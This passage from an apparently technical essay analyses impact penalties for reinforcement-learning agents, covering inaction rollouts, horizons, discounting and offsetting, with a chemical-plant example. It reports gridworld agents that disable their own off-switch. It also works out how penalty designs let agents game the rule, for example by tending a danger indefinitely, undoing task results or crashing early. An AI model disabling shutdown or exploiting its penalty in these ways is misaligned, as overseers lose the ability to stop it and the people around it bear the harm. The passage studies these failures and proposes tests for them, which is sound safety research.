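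Turner and colleagues tested this in five small worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. Depending on the world, the agent must not push a crate into a corner it can't be retrieved from, bump into a pacing human, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a human. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and the researchers subtracted 2 from a hidden score if it caused the side effect. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps.

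The penalty was based on 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. To calculate the penalty for an action, they simulated the action followed by noops up to the ninth time step, then compared how well they could do on the auxiliary rewards from there with how well they could do after noops alone. The team then changed one design choice at a time.

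| Version | Off-switch world | Failures elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Full version: stepwise baseline, rollouts, absolute difference | Leaves the switch alone | None |
| No model, so a one-step comparison | Disables the switch | None |
| Truncated difference | Disables the switch | None |
| Starting-state baseline | Disables the switch | Stops the pallet |
| Initial inaction baseline | Leaves the switch alone | Puts the vase back |
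| Relative reachability, with the initial inaction baseline and truncated difference | Disables the switch | Puts the vase back |
| No penalty | Disables the switch | Crate and human |

In the off-switch world, the agent can reach its goal only if it disables the switch within two steps. The best outcome is for the agent to let the shutdown happen and earn nothing. The version without a model failed only in this world, for the reason given in the calculation above.

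Raising the penalty's weight, λ, did not solve the problem. The agent without a model left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. The team had scaled the penalty so that ending the episode at the goal, after which no auxiliary reward is attainable, incurs a penalty of exactly λ. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so with λ above 1 the agent never finishes a task that ends that way. No value of λ would therefore have given a designer an agent that both left the switch alone and finished such a task.

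The third row of the table shows that rollouts are not enough by themselves. The agent in that row simulated the shutdown correctly, but a truncated difference leaves out the gain from staying on. At the chemical plant, the delayed effect is a loss, so the truncated version does penalize the launch.

The contrast between the first two rows is clear, but those agents differ in more than the rollout, since one plans with a perfect model and the other learns by trial and error. The learner's success in the other four worlds suggests that poor learning wasn't the cause. The evidence that rollouts catch a delayed effect comes from only one tiny world, in which the effect arrives within two steps. That world also contains nothing for the agent to tend, so it tests only the launch half of the problem.

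Krakovna and colleagues could not add a second test from their off-switch world because their recursion assumes that a noop leads from each state to exactly one next state, which is not true in that world. For the stepwise baseline, they refer readers to Turner's results. Their conveyor-belt agents with the stepwise baseline did use rollouts, and those agents' good scores at least indicate that rollouts need not bring back interference or offsetting.

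### A model of the world without the agent's help

A rollout needs a model that predicts what happens while the agent is idle. Lindner and colleagues say that collecting rollouts requires a simulator or model of the environment, and both gridworld teams gave their agents a perfect one. If the penalty comes after the action, the agent can observe the resulting state, so the model only has to predict what happens during the noops. If the agent plans ahead, the model must also cover its own actions.

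Engineers at a chemical plant may know quite well what happens when nobody attends to a reaction, but a learning agent has a harder time finding out what would happen if it stopped. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) computed a related penalty, which used the initial inaction baseline, without a perfect model. Their agent recorded what followed each noop it took, and it assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried one. In their gridworlds, this worked about as well as an exact model.

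At the plant, the same shortcut would fail badly. An agent that had never left a reaction alone would assume that a running plant keeps running. Both simulated futures would then be free of harm, so the launch would carry no penalty until the agent had caused one explosion. The more reliably an agent tends its processes, the less it learns about what they do without it. Somebody has to supply that knowledge or let the agent practise in a simulator where explosions are harmless.

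Partial errors in the model also matter. When the outcome of a noop is uncertain, the recursion has to average the rollout value over the possible next states. Suppose the model predicts that an untended reaction explodes half the time and otherwise dies down. The penalty for launching is then 49.5, just under the reward of 50, so the agent goes ahead even though the real reaction always explodes. At β = 1, the penalty deters the launch only if the model puts the chance of an explosion above about 51%. An agent that searches widely for plans with low penalties will also tend to find those whose dangers its model underestimates.

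If a designer estimates the averages from a handful of simulated futures, the simulations where the agent acts should contain the same chance events as those where it stops. Otherwise a storm that hits the plant in one simulation but not the other looks like an effect of the agent's action. A penalty based on the absolute difference would then penalize the agent for good or bad luck.

The model also has to specify what people do while the agent is idle. If it includes an operator who notices that the agent has stopped and winds the reaction down in time, the launch incurs no penalty. That is correct if the plant has such an operator on every shift. Otherwise, it brings back the zero penalty that the rollout was meant to remove, so a reviewer should check who intervenes in the simulation.

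### Larger worlds

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports tests of attainable utility in a much larger setting called SafeLife. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. Its worlds have billions of states, and some worlds change at random. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and its reward is unaffected if it destroys fragile green patterns on the way. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

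The penalty used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network had derived from random exploration. The thesis compares the penalized agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy static version | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, static version with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
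| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, although the researchers evaluated the agents in the same worlds they had trained in. Turner dropped the rollouts in SafeLife and used the one-step comparison with a noop, so the results do not show whether rollouts work at this scale. A rollout in SafeLife would have to forecast a chaotic pattern, and in the worlds with random events a single forecast would not be enough.

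To score the agents afterwards, the researchers ran the world forward without an agent over the whole episode, which they could do because they owned the simulator. The penalty during training, by contrast, used only a learned estimate of the value of a noop. A developer who has a simulator but no reliable model inside the agent could likewise audit the agent by running inaction rollouts from states it has reached.

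More recent work has not filled the gap. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents, but it compares each action with a cautious baseline action in a single step. It also assumes that the baseline action is safe, and a noop at a running plant is not safe.

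## Choosing how far the simulation looks and what the agent does in it

So far the untended reaction has exploded after a single noop, so even a very short rollout includes the explosion. Many dangers are slower. Suppose the plant switches to a reaction that explodes only after 20 noops in a row, and each "tend" resets the countdown to 20. The rule's result here depends on how many steps the rollout covers, how heavily it discounts later steps, and what the agent does in the simulated future.

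### A countdown longer than the horizon

The horizon is the number of future steps that a rollout covers. Let it be nine, and let the rule compare the harm in the two simulated futures at the end, as Turner and colleagues do. An agent that tends at every step then gets these penalties:

| State and action | End of the rollout after the action | End of the rollout after a noop instead | Truncated penalty |
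|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: launch | No harm, 11 steps left | No harm, plant idle | 0 |
| Running: tend | No harm, 11 steps left | No harm, 10 steps left | 0 |
| Running: wind down | No harm, plant idle | No harm, 10 steps left | 0 |

If the agent waits to tend until the explosion is only five steps away, the future without tending does contain the explosion. Tending is then 100 better than the baseline, which truncation also turns into a penalty of 0. The agent can continue this way for a year without a penalty, although the plant is never more than 20 steps from exploding.

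The penalty for the launch is 0 at every horizon up to 19 and 100 at every horizon from 20 on. A designer who doubles the horizon from 9 to 18 sees no change in any penalty, and so gets no warning that the horizon is still too short. Turner and colleagues report that the length of the rollout made little difference to their results, as long as it left time for the relevant events. In their off-switch world, those events took two steps. In one of their 20-step episodes, a reaction launched on the first step would have exploded just after the episode ended, so even their hidden score would not have counted it.

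A fixed horizon also favours slow dangers over fast ones. Suppose the agent can earn its reward of 50 with either of two reactions. One explodes after 5 noops and does harm of 100, and the other explodes after 20 and does harm of 1,000. The nine-step rule penalises the first by 100 and the second by nothing, so the agent chooses the reaction that is ten times worse. To prevent this, the horizon has to be as long as the slowest danger the agent could start, and the designer may not know how long that is. Naiff and Goel list the difficulty of making the horizon long enough as one of the two main problems with this kind of baseline.

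*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that accounts for events beyond a short simulation by adding the rewards of the first few steps to an estimate of the long-term value after them. In one test world, planning five steps ahead worked much better than planning one, but nine steps ended up no better than five.

An impact penalty could use this idea by adding an estimate of the harm still to come after the nine noops. At the plant, a good estimate would be 100, so the penalty for the launch would be 100. But the planner's estimate comes from the agent's own value function, which assumes the agent keeps acting. An agent that tends the plant well can expect no explosion, so its value function would leave that harm out. The penalty needs a separate estimate, trained on what happens when the agent stops.

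To find out whether a horizon is too short, a tester can halt the agent at random moments in a simulator and keep the simulation running for many times the length of the horizon. With a nine-step horizon, the penalty leaves out any harm that first appears after the ninth step. It also helps to add a known danger to the test world with a delay just longer than the horizon. Recomputing the penalties at a few different horizons takes less computation, but the results for 9 and 18 steps would agree here and both would be wrong.

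### Discounting a distant explosion

The discounted sum that Krakovna and colleagues use has no last step. In it, a lasting harm of 100 that begins d steps ahead counts as

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=d}^{\infty} \gamma^k \cdot 100 = 100\,\gamma^d$$

At γ = 0.99, launching the reaction with the 20-step countdown carries a penalty of 82, which is more than the reward from the run, so the agent leaves the plant idle. The table gives the results for slower reactions and other discount factors.

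| γ | Explosion after 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | Delay at which the penalty falls below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82 | 37 | 0.66 | 69 steps |
| 0.996 | 92 | 67 | 13 | 173 steps |
| 0.999 | 98 | 90 | 61 | 693 steps |

With γ = 0.99, an explosion 100 or 500 steps away costs less than the reward of 50, and the agent launches the reaction. (This counts the reward at face value, as if it came soon after the launch.)

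How long 500 steps last depends on how often the agent acts. For an agent that acts once a second, they last a little over eight minutes. If engineers make the agent act twice as often and leave γ unchanged, every delay takes twice as many steps, and the discounted penalty for the same explosion falls from 37 to 13.

Raising the penalty's weight β is a poor remedy. β would have to be above 76 to deter a launch with a 500-step countdown. At that weight, the agent would turn down a job worth 50 to avoid an immediate harm of 0.7.

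A better remedy is to give the penalty its own discount factor, closer to 1 than the one for rewards. Discounting rewards makes learning easier, but an explosion is just as bad if it happens eight minutes later.

There are limits to how close γ can get to 1. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that a standard learning algorithm failed on one task once γ rose above 0.99, even though the task had a fixed end. In their world with the crate, Turner and colleagues got the best results with γ at about 0.996. Performance fell at higher values because the agent needed more experience to learn how well it could do on its auxiliary rewards. Both results are about learning long-term values by trial and error. A rollout that only adds up harm avoids that difficulty, but it needs a model that stays accurate for longer.

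A tester can find a bad discount factor by offering the agent the same process with several delays. If the agent refuses a reaction with a 20-step delay but launches one with a 100-step delay, it is responding to the delay, since the two are otherwise the same.

### What a long simulation asks of the model

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is a common measure of how far ahead a discount factor γ reaches. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. About 37% of the total weight lies beyond this horizon, so the model has to stay accurate for even longer.

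Research on planning with learned models suggests that an agent with a poor model should plan less far ahead. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues that a planner does best with an intermediate discount factor, which should rise as the model learns from more data. With a higher discount factor, the planner looks further ahead and more policies could be optimal, so it is more likely that one of them looks good only because of a mistake in the model. *POMRL* (2022) also finds that an agent should plan further ahead when it has more data or better prior knowledge of its world.

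I would be wrong to carry this advice over to a penalty unchanged, though it is tempting.

A planner that simulates too few steps loses a little reward, but a penalty calculated from too few steps will be close to zero for a distant explosion, which is the problem rollouts are meant to fix. If the model is too weak to predict 500 steps ahead, nobody knows what the abandoned reaction will do by then, and a cautious rule would increase the penalty because of that uncertainty.

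Errors build up because the simulation feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rough size of the error after H steps as

$$\frac{\epsilon\, L^H}{L-1}$$

Here ε is the largest error in a single step, and L is the factor by which a small gap between two states can grow in one step. With ε = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the upper limit on the accumulated error is about 0.02 after nine steps, 0.07 after 20 and 138 after 100. This limit is for worlds in which gaps grow, and the errors stay small where gaps shrink.

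Tests of recent learned models support this, though not uniformly. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a model with low short-term error became unstable over longer simulations and its error grew exponentially, while three other models degraded less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared three models on recorded robot tasks. Their predictions looked alike early on, but by step 100 one model's predictions were severely corrupted in all three recordings shown. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) inserted a false fact into a simulated world made of text and found that step-by-step simulation kept carrying it forward. At the plant, such a fact might be that an operator is on duty.

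Short-term accuracy is a poor guide to which model to use. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on one navigation task, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner. The comparison was small, and the versions also differed in how much past context they used. Still, a designer who needs 500-step predictions should test the model over 500 steps.

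Models built for control may never have had to pass such a test. *HaM-World* (2026) points out that a planner replans from a real observation after every step, so it needs accurate predictions for only about 3 to 12 steps. An inaction rollout has no real observations to correct it, because the agent does not actually stop.

Better engineering can reduce the build-up of errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) did this by running 100 models side by side, where earlier work used about five, and by normalising the values inside each network. The spread among the 100 predictions also gives designers a measure of uncertainty that they can penalise. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

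The model errors that affect the penalty most are those that change whether the plant explodes. Suppose that at each simulated step the model has a 1% chance of wrongly letting the reaction die down for good. The simulation then reaches an explosion d steps away with probability 0.99^d, and for a 500-step countdown it predicts an expected harm of 0.66. This error has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99, and raising γ cannot undo it. The test with several delays can distinguish model error from discounting. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, the penalty should be 37, so a penalty of 13 means that model error is reducing the remaining probability of reaching the explosion by another 1% at every step.

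A long horizon can also make penalties too large. Lindner and colleagues observe that in a chaotic world, where tiny disturbances grow, any action leads to a future very different from the one without it. The agent then does nothing, or the designer lowers the penalty's weight until it no longer prevents real side effects. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which might affect the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of two particular futures, but they knew of no method that did so. A designer can test for this problem by checking whether the penalty for a trivial action, such as moving a cup, keeps rising as the horizon grows.

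### What the agent does in the simulated future

In all these rollouts, the agent does nothing after the action being judged. Lindner and colleagues object that this rules out any series of actions. An agent that jumps, for example, cannot prepare its landing in the simulation. If a bad landing would do harm of 100, the rule penalizes the agent by 100 for taking off, even if it has landed safely a thousand times. The same problem arises with lifting a full pan and with many other tasks that are safe at the beginning and the end but not in the middle.

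They propose simulating the agent's current policy, the rule by which it now chooses actions. The simulated jump then ends in a landing and incurs no penalty. But at the plant, the simulated agent tends the reaction and winds it down, so the launch incurs no penalty either. The same is true of any dangerous process the agent plans to keep tending, however much harm would follow if the agent stopped.

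Simulating noops tests whether the process can be stopped safely, while simulating the agent's policy tests whether the process will go wrong if nobody stops it. The table leaves out discounting and assumes the rollouts are long enough.

| Action under judgement | Harm if the agent then stops | Harm if the agent then follows its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Taking off for a jump that it will land | 100 | 0 |
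| Launching a reaction that it will tend cleanly | 100 | 0 |
| Launching a reaction that it will tend with one leak | 100 | 10 |
| Filling a sound tank with waste that it will later empty into a river | 0 | 30 |

In the last row, a rule with noops applies no penalty for filling the tank but applies a penalty of 30 when the agent opens the valve, which is early enough to deter the agent.

Simulating the policy also complicates the baseline. Lindner and colleagues regard noops as the logical choice for the baseline, but then the two futures differ in everything the agent does later. If an agent plans a repair at step 30 that will leak 10 units, every action from step 1 to step 30, even a noop, carries a penalty of 10, and the penalties for that one leak total 300.

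Using the policy on both sides of the comparison is worse. Suppose an agent plans to launch the original reaction, which explodes after a single noop, and then abandon it. If it launches now, the explosion counts as 99 at γ = 0.99. If it takes a noop first, its policy launches the reaction one step later and the explosion counts as 98. The penalty for launching is therefore about 1, even though the agent intends to let the plant explode.

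Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, adds a practical objection. (Vika is Krakovna's username on the forum LessWrong.) Simulating the agent's policy requires a complete model of the environment, not just a model of what follows a noop. The penalty also changes as the agent learns. An agent that is still bad at tending its reactions loses control of them in the simulation and is penalized for starting them, but the penalty shrinks as the agent improves.

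A designer could instead simulate the policy with a small chance of halting at each step. With the 1% chance used for the plant earlier, the penalty is 1 for a jump with one step in the air and about 40 for a launch followed by fifty steps of tending. This is reasonable for random faults but fits deliberate shutdowns less well, because operators are most likely to stop an agent when something already looks wrong. The launch is also still worth 10 to the agent after a penalty of 40.

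If simulating noops is too strict for a task, the agent refuses safe work in testing, such as a jump that it lands every time once the tester removes the penalty. Simulating the agent's own policy can be too lenient, which is harder to detect because the log looks clean. To find the problem, the tester has to halt the agent at each step of a run and watch what follows. At the plant, every halt while the reaction is running leads to an explosion that the penalty did not account for.

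### Judging a window of steps at once

Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps, and the rule compares the result with doing nothing for τ steps. A jump and its landing both fit inside the window, so the rule doesn't penalize the jump.

Inside the window, the agent has a reason to offset its effects. Naiff and Goel think this may be desirable over short periods, as when the agent opens a door and then shuts it. Undoing old changes is more dangerous because people may have made decisions that rely on them, and a short window limits this danger. But the agent can also undo the result of its task, for instance by putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt before the window closes.

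The penalty doesn't cover harm that comes after the window. Suppose τ is 10 at the plant with the 20-step countdown. The agent launches the reaction and tends it for nine steps, and neither future contains harm when the window ends. The next window starts with the reaction already running, and the agent can continue this way indefinitely.

Adding an inaction rollout at the end of each window would help. Vika recommends something similar for a baseline that restarts whenever the agent earns a reward. With a long enough rollout, a plan that leaves the reaction running at the tenth step gets a penalty of 100 before discounting, and a plan that winds it down by then gets no penalty. The rule now allows danger for up to ten steps at a time, so τ should be no longer than the task requires.

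The agent also has to carry out the plan that was tested against the rule. If it can choose a new ten-step plan after every step, each plan can end by winding the reaction down, yet the agent may never reach that step. A tester can check for this by comparing the agent's plans with its actions. The tester can also shift the start of the windows by a few steps. If the agent's behaviour changes when only the boundaries move, it is responding to the rule's timetable.

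## What the penalty does once the process is running

With an accurate model and a long enough rollout, launching the reaction carries a penalty of 99, which deters the agent when the run is worth 50. Suppose the run is worth 150, and the owner pays when the last batch leaves the plant, while the reaction is still running. The agent now gains by launching despite the penalty, and the designer may well agree that it should launch. But somebody still has to wind the reaction down afterwards, and the rollouts give the agent no reason to do it.

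### The open door and the red light

Krakovna and colleagues described this problem in 2020 with an example. An agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Let the broken vase count as a harm of 10, and leave out discounting. A stepwise rule with rollouts then gives these penalties:

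1. The agent opens the door. If it does nothing from then on, the vase breaks, whereas the vase would have stayed whole behind a closed door. The penalty is 10.
2. If the agent now leaves the door open, the vase breaks in both simulated futures, because the baseline also starts from an open door. The penalty is 0.
3. If the agent closes the door instead, the vase stays whole, while in the baseline it breaks. Closing the door is 10 better than the baseline, and the truncated penalty for an improvement is 0.

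The agent receives a penalty of 10 for opening the door whether or not it closes the door afterwards, as Lindner and colleagues also point out. If closing the door delays the agent even slightly, it does better to leave the door open. The rollout correctly predicted what would happen if the agent stopped after opening the door, but the penalty stays the same when the agent goes on to prevent the damage.

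The 2020 paper concludes that the agent has no incentive to avoid leaving the door open. Krakovna went further in her AXRP interview, saying that the stepwise baseline would penalize closing it. Both statements can be right, depending on the deviation measure. An absolute difference gives closing the door a penalty of 10, because the vase stays intact, whereas in the baseline it breaks. Even truncated relative reachability can penalize closing the door. In two of the example's six states, the vase is broken and the agent is outside or at the store. If the agent can't reopen the door from outside, closing it makes both states unreachable, although they are still reachable from the baseline. Losing two of six states gives a penalty of about 0.33.

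Krakovna gives a second example with higher stakes. An agent drives along a straight road and gets its reward at the far end. Once it has accelerated, a noop keeps the car moving at the same speed, through a red light and into a pedestrian. The rollout penalizes the agent for the collision when it accelerates. After that, driving through the red light is the default, so it adds no penalty. Braking does not cancel the earlier penalty if the penalty is truncated, and if it is absolute, braking adds another penalty of the same size.

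### The sum of the differences

A short calculation shows why the agent has nothing to gain by cleaning up. Let the stopping harm F(s) be the total lasting harm if the agent does nothing from state s on, including any harm that has already happened:

$$F(s) = \lim_{k\to\infty} H(N^k(s))$$

An idle plant has F = 0. A running plant and an exploded one both have F = 100.

Taking one noop and then doing nothing forever is the same as doing nothing forever. In a deterministic world, F is therefore the same before and after a noop, so F(N(s)) = F(s). The signed difference for one action becomes

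$$F(s_{t+1}) - F(N(s_t)) = F(s_{t+1}) - F(s_t)$$

Over a whole run, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(F(s_{t+1}) - F(s_t)\big) = F(s_T) - F(s_0)$$

The signed version penalizes the agent for the difference between F at the end and F at the start. The truncated version adds up only the rises in F, and the absolute version adds up the sizes of both rises and falls. Launching the reaction raises F by 100, tending it leaves F unchanged, and winding it down lowers F by 100.

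| Plan | Signed | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Launch, tend, wind down | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Launch, tend, let the plant explode | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a reward of 150, winding down is the best plan under the signed version, scoring 150 against 50 for the explosion. Under the truncated version both plans score 50, so the agent is indifferent between them. Under the absolute version the explosion scores 50 and winding down scores −50. Raising the weight β makes launching less attractive, but it does not break the tie in the truncated version, and it lowers the score for winding down even further in the absolute version.

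The truncated version can also give the agent a reason to keep the reaction going. Suppose the plant has two batches to make with a long break between them. If the agent winds the reaction down for the break, it incurs a penalty of 100 for each launch, or 200 in total, but if it tends the reaction through the break, it incurs only the first 100. The driver is likewise penalized again for accelerating after the red light if there is another obstacle further on. The penalty does not depend on how long the danger lasts, although a longer run leaves more time for something to halt the agent.

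An owner who anticipates this can withhold the 150 until the plant is idle again. Under the truncated version, winding down then scores 50 and letting the plant explode scores −100. This is a good precaution against any danger the designer has thought of, but the impact penalty was supposed to cover the others, such as a door nobody mentioned when sending the agent to the store.

Testers can easily miss the problem because many test environments end the run when the agent reaches its goal. To see whether an agent cleans up, they have to let the run continue for some time after the last reward.

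### What the calculation assumes

The calculation is a few lines of arithmetic, not a published theorem about impact penalties. It assumes that the total harm is finite, that the rollouts continue until all of it has happened, and that a noop means the same thing in the baseline as in the rollouts. It leaves out discounting.

When chance events are involved, the differences in the signed version still add up in the same way if F is an average over what might happen, because its value before a noop equals its average value afterwards. The other two versions start to penalize luck. Suppose an abandoned reaction explodes half the time and otherwise dies down, so that F is 50 while it runs and either 100 or 0 after a noop. If the rule compares the real outcome with the average, the truncated penalty for doing nothing is 50 or 0, which averages 25. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*,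 a forum post about this baseline, notes in a footnote that the penalty for an agent that only ever takes noops is zero in a deterministic world but otherwise partly measures how random the environment is. Using the same chance events on both sides of the comparison brings the penalty for a noop back to zero.

The closest published result is about potential-based reward shaping, a way of giving a learning agent hints without changing what it ultimately tries to do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates the need for it with a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. The agent may learn to touch the ball, step back and touch it again instead of trying to win. The cure is to give a score Φ to every state and let the bonus be

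$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ here is simply the next state. The survey credits a 1999 paper with the proof that such bonuses change the total reward only by a constant. Stepping back from the ball then costs what approaching it earned. Without discounting, the signed penalty has this form, with Φ = −F. Truncation and absolute values break it, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) stresses that bonuses outside this form come with no such guarantee.

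Under the guarantee, the extra term never changes which policy is best. That property is useful for a hint but defeats the purpose of a penalty, so a designer should not take the guarantee as a recommendation. The signed penalty still influences the agent because different plans end with different values of F. If a designer rewrote the penalty to match the discounted formula exactly, it would deter nothing in a task that never ends.

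### Discounting makes tending count

With a discount factor of 0.99, the rollout value is 0 for an idle plant, −99 for a running one and −100 for an exploded one. This gives the following penalties for the original reaction, which explodes after a single noop:

| Action | Signed | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Tend | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wind down | −100 | 0 | 100 |
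| Noop while running | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tending now makes a small difference because it postpones the explosion by one step, and a later explosion counts as slightly less bad in the discounted sum. For the absolute version, this is much better than the one-step rule, which penalized every clean step of tending by 100. But the agent still receives a penalty of 100 for winding the reaction down. A run with fifty steps of tending has a total penalty of 249 if the agent winds the reaction down at the end and 149 if it lets the plant explode.

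In the signed version, the agent earns 1 for every step in which it postpones the explosion. If it simply adds up its rewards, it has a reason to tend the reaction for as long as it can. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes this as a general problem with per-step bonuses, which can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task.

Whether this happens at the plant depends on the agent's own discounting. Suppose it discounts its rewards by 0.99, as the rollouts do. Launching the reaction incurs a penalty of 99 now, and winding it down one step later earns back 100, which is worth 99 today. The two cancel, even if the agent tends the reaction in between. But if the agent discounts by only 0.999 while the rollouts use 0.99, it gains 0.9 for each step it delays winding down. To avoid rewarding delay, the discount factor in the rollouts should be at least as close to 1 as the agent's own.

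### What a refund rewards

On these figures, the signed version looks like the best choice because it deters the agent from leaving a disaster behind and offsets the penalty for the launch once the danger is gone. But it gives the agent the same credit for anything else that lowers F.

Suppose the owner wants the agent to air the house and rewards it for opening the door. Opening the door incurs a penalty of 10 because of the vase, and closing it cancels that penalty. The agent opens the door, collects its reward and closes the door again before any fresh air gets in. The states and the values of F are the same as on the trip to the store, so any rule that rewards closing the door there also rewards closing it here. But the open door was only a means of getting out on that trip, whereas here it is the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues draw this distinction between good and bad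 offsetting, but F does not capture it.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, had earlier proposed a larger test of the same kind. If an agent builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution, people want it to clean the pollution up. But if it develops a cure for cancer, people live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, and nobody wants the agent to undo those effects. Krakovna told him that she had no good way of separating the two cases, though she now prefers to allow offsetting by comparing with a world in which the agent has been idle from the start. Lindner and colleagues also call offsetting an unsolved problem, since existing baselines either remove the incentive to offset or allow both wanted and unwanted offsetting.

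Refunds for lowering F also bring back interference. If the agent's measure counts the owner eating a sandwich as a loss, F is above zero while he is on his way to the kitchen to eat it. Taking the sandwich away lowers F, so the signed version rewards the agent for doing so. The truncated version doesn't, which is a good reason to use it.

Worse, an agent can offset one harm with an unrelated improvement. Suppose it launches a reaction at the first plant and lets it explode, then winds down a reaction someone else started at the second plant. The signed penalties add up to 100 − 100 = 0, even though the agent blew up a plant. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects uses the no-action baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, whereas other work uses a similar baseline as a reference for judging performance. A signed sum blurs this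 difference because it scores the whole run by how the world ends up compared with stopping at the start, so a good deed counts as much as avoiding a harm.

A designer could limit the damage by tracking penalties separately for each source of harm and never giving back more than the agent has lost for that source. The agent would then regain its 100 for winding down its own reaction, and gain nothing for taking the sandwich or making the second plant safe. It would still lose 100 if the first plant exploded. This is more complicated than a stepwise penalty because it requires a record of what the agent has been penalized for. It also doesn't solve the airing problem, since the agent was penalized for opening that door.

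### Steering round every bend

The calculation with F treats harm as a single number. Most of this research instead uses value-difference measures that track many sources of value separately, and truncate or take the absolute value of each difference before adding them up. This creates another problem once a process is running.

Take the car on the winding road, and put a tree at each bend. If the driver stops steering, the car hits the nearest tree. If the driver steers round that bend and then stops, the car hits the next one. Let each tree be a separate source of value, with a harm of 100 if the car hits it, and leave out discounting. Compared with a noop, steering saves the first tree and condemns the second. The rule then has four ways to score one bend:

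| How the rule combines the two trees | Penalty for one bend |
|---|---|
| Signed difference | 0 |
| Truncated, harms added up first | 0 |
| Truncated, each tree separately | 100 |
| Absolute, each tree separately | 200 |

After ten bends, the third version has penalized the agent by 1,000 and the fourth by 2,000, although the car has not touched a tree. A noop at any bend incurs no penalty. Unless staying on the road earns the agent more than 100 per bend, a truncated penalty gives it a reason to crash at the first bend.

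Krakovna concedes in the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that a stepwise baseline with rollouts can repeatedly penalize actions such as turning the wheel to stay on the road, and calls this a general issue with inaction rollouts that needs fixing. She doesn't calculate the penalty there, and its size depends heavily on how the designer describes the harm. At the chemical plant, every step of tending postpones the same explosion, so a truncated penalty is zero and an absolute one is only 1. If each step moved the danger to a different tank, and the measure valued each tank separately, every step of tending would be penalized about as much as launching.

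Adding up the harms before truncating removes the repeated penalty, but it also means that an action that destroys one thing and saves another of equal value goes unpenalized. The same choice arose with the two medical treatments, where truncating patient by patient revealed deaths that the average hid. Adding up the harms makes sense for a driver, to whom the two trees are interchangeable threats, but not for patients. I don't think one choice works for all sources of harm, so the rule should state which of them may cancel out.

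A tester can check for the problem by having a competent agent control something that needs constant correction, without causing damage, and plotting the total penalty against time. If the total keeps rising in proportion to the number of corrections, the rule is penalizing the agent for crashes that never happen.

### Smaller harms beside a larger one

With rollouts, the explosion appears in both simulated futures, so it no longer exempts every leak from the penalty. The penalty for a leak of 10 now depends on whether the leak makes the explosion's damage worse.

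Suppose first that the two harms add up. The leak poisons a stream that the explosion would not reach, so a leak followed by an explosion does harm of 110. Just after the leak, the rollout value is

$$0.01 \times (-10) + 0.99 \times (-110) = -109$$

The baseline is an exploded plant with a value of −100, so the penalty for this step is 9. The leak adds 10, and the rule subtracts 1 because the agent also postponed the explosion. This penalty is close to what a designer would want.

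Now suppose the leak poisons ground inside the plant that the explosion would ruin anyway. A leak followed by an explosion then does harm of only 100, and the rollout value after the leak is

$$0.01 \times (-10) + 0.99 \times (-100) = -99.1$$

This is better than −100, so the truncated penalty is 0. The absolute penalty is 0.9, slightly less than the penalty of 1 for a clean step of tending. If the agent later winds the reaction down, there is no explosion, but the poisoned ground is a real loss that the truncated rule never penalized.

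The totals for a whole run show where, if anywhere, each version picks up the leak. In this run, the agent launches the reaction, tends it once and winds it down. The table again leaves out discounting.

| Run | Signed | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Leak of 10 that adds to the explosion | 10 | 110 | 210 |
| Leak of 10 that the explosion would have caused anyway | 10 | 100 | 190 |

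At the end of the run, the signed version penalizes the agent for the overlapping leak, because winding down subtracts 90 from the penalty instead of 100. Under the absolute version, the leak lowers the agent's total penalty by 10, because there is less to save and winding down is therefore a smaller departure from the baseline.

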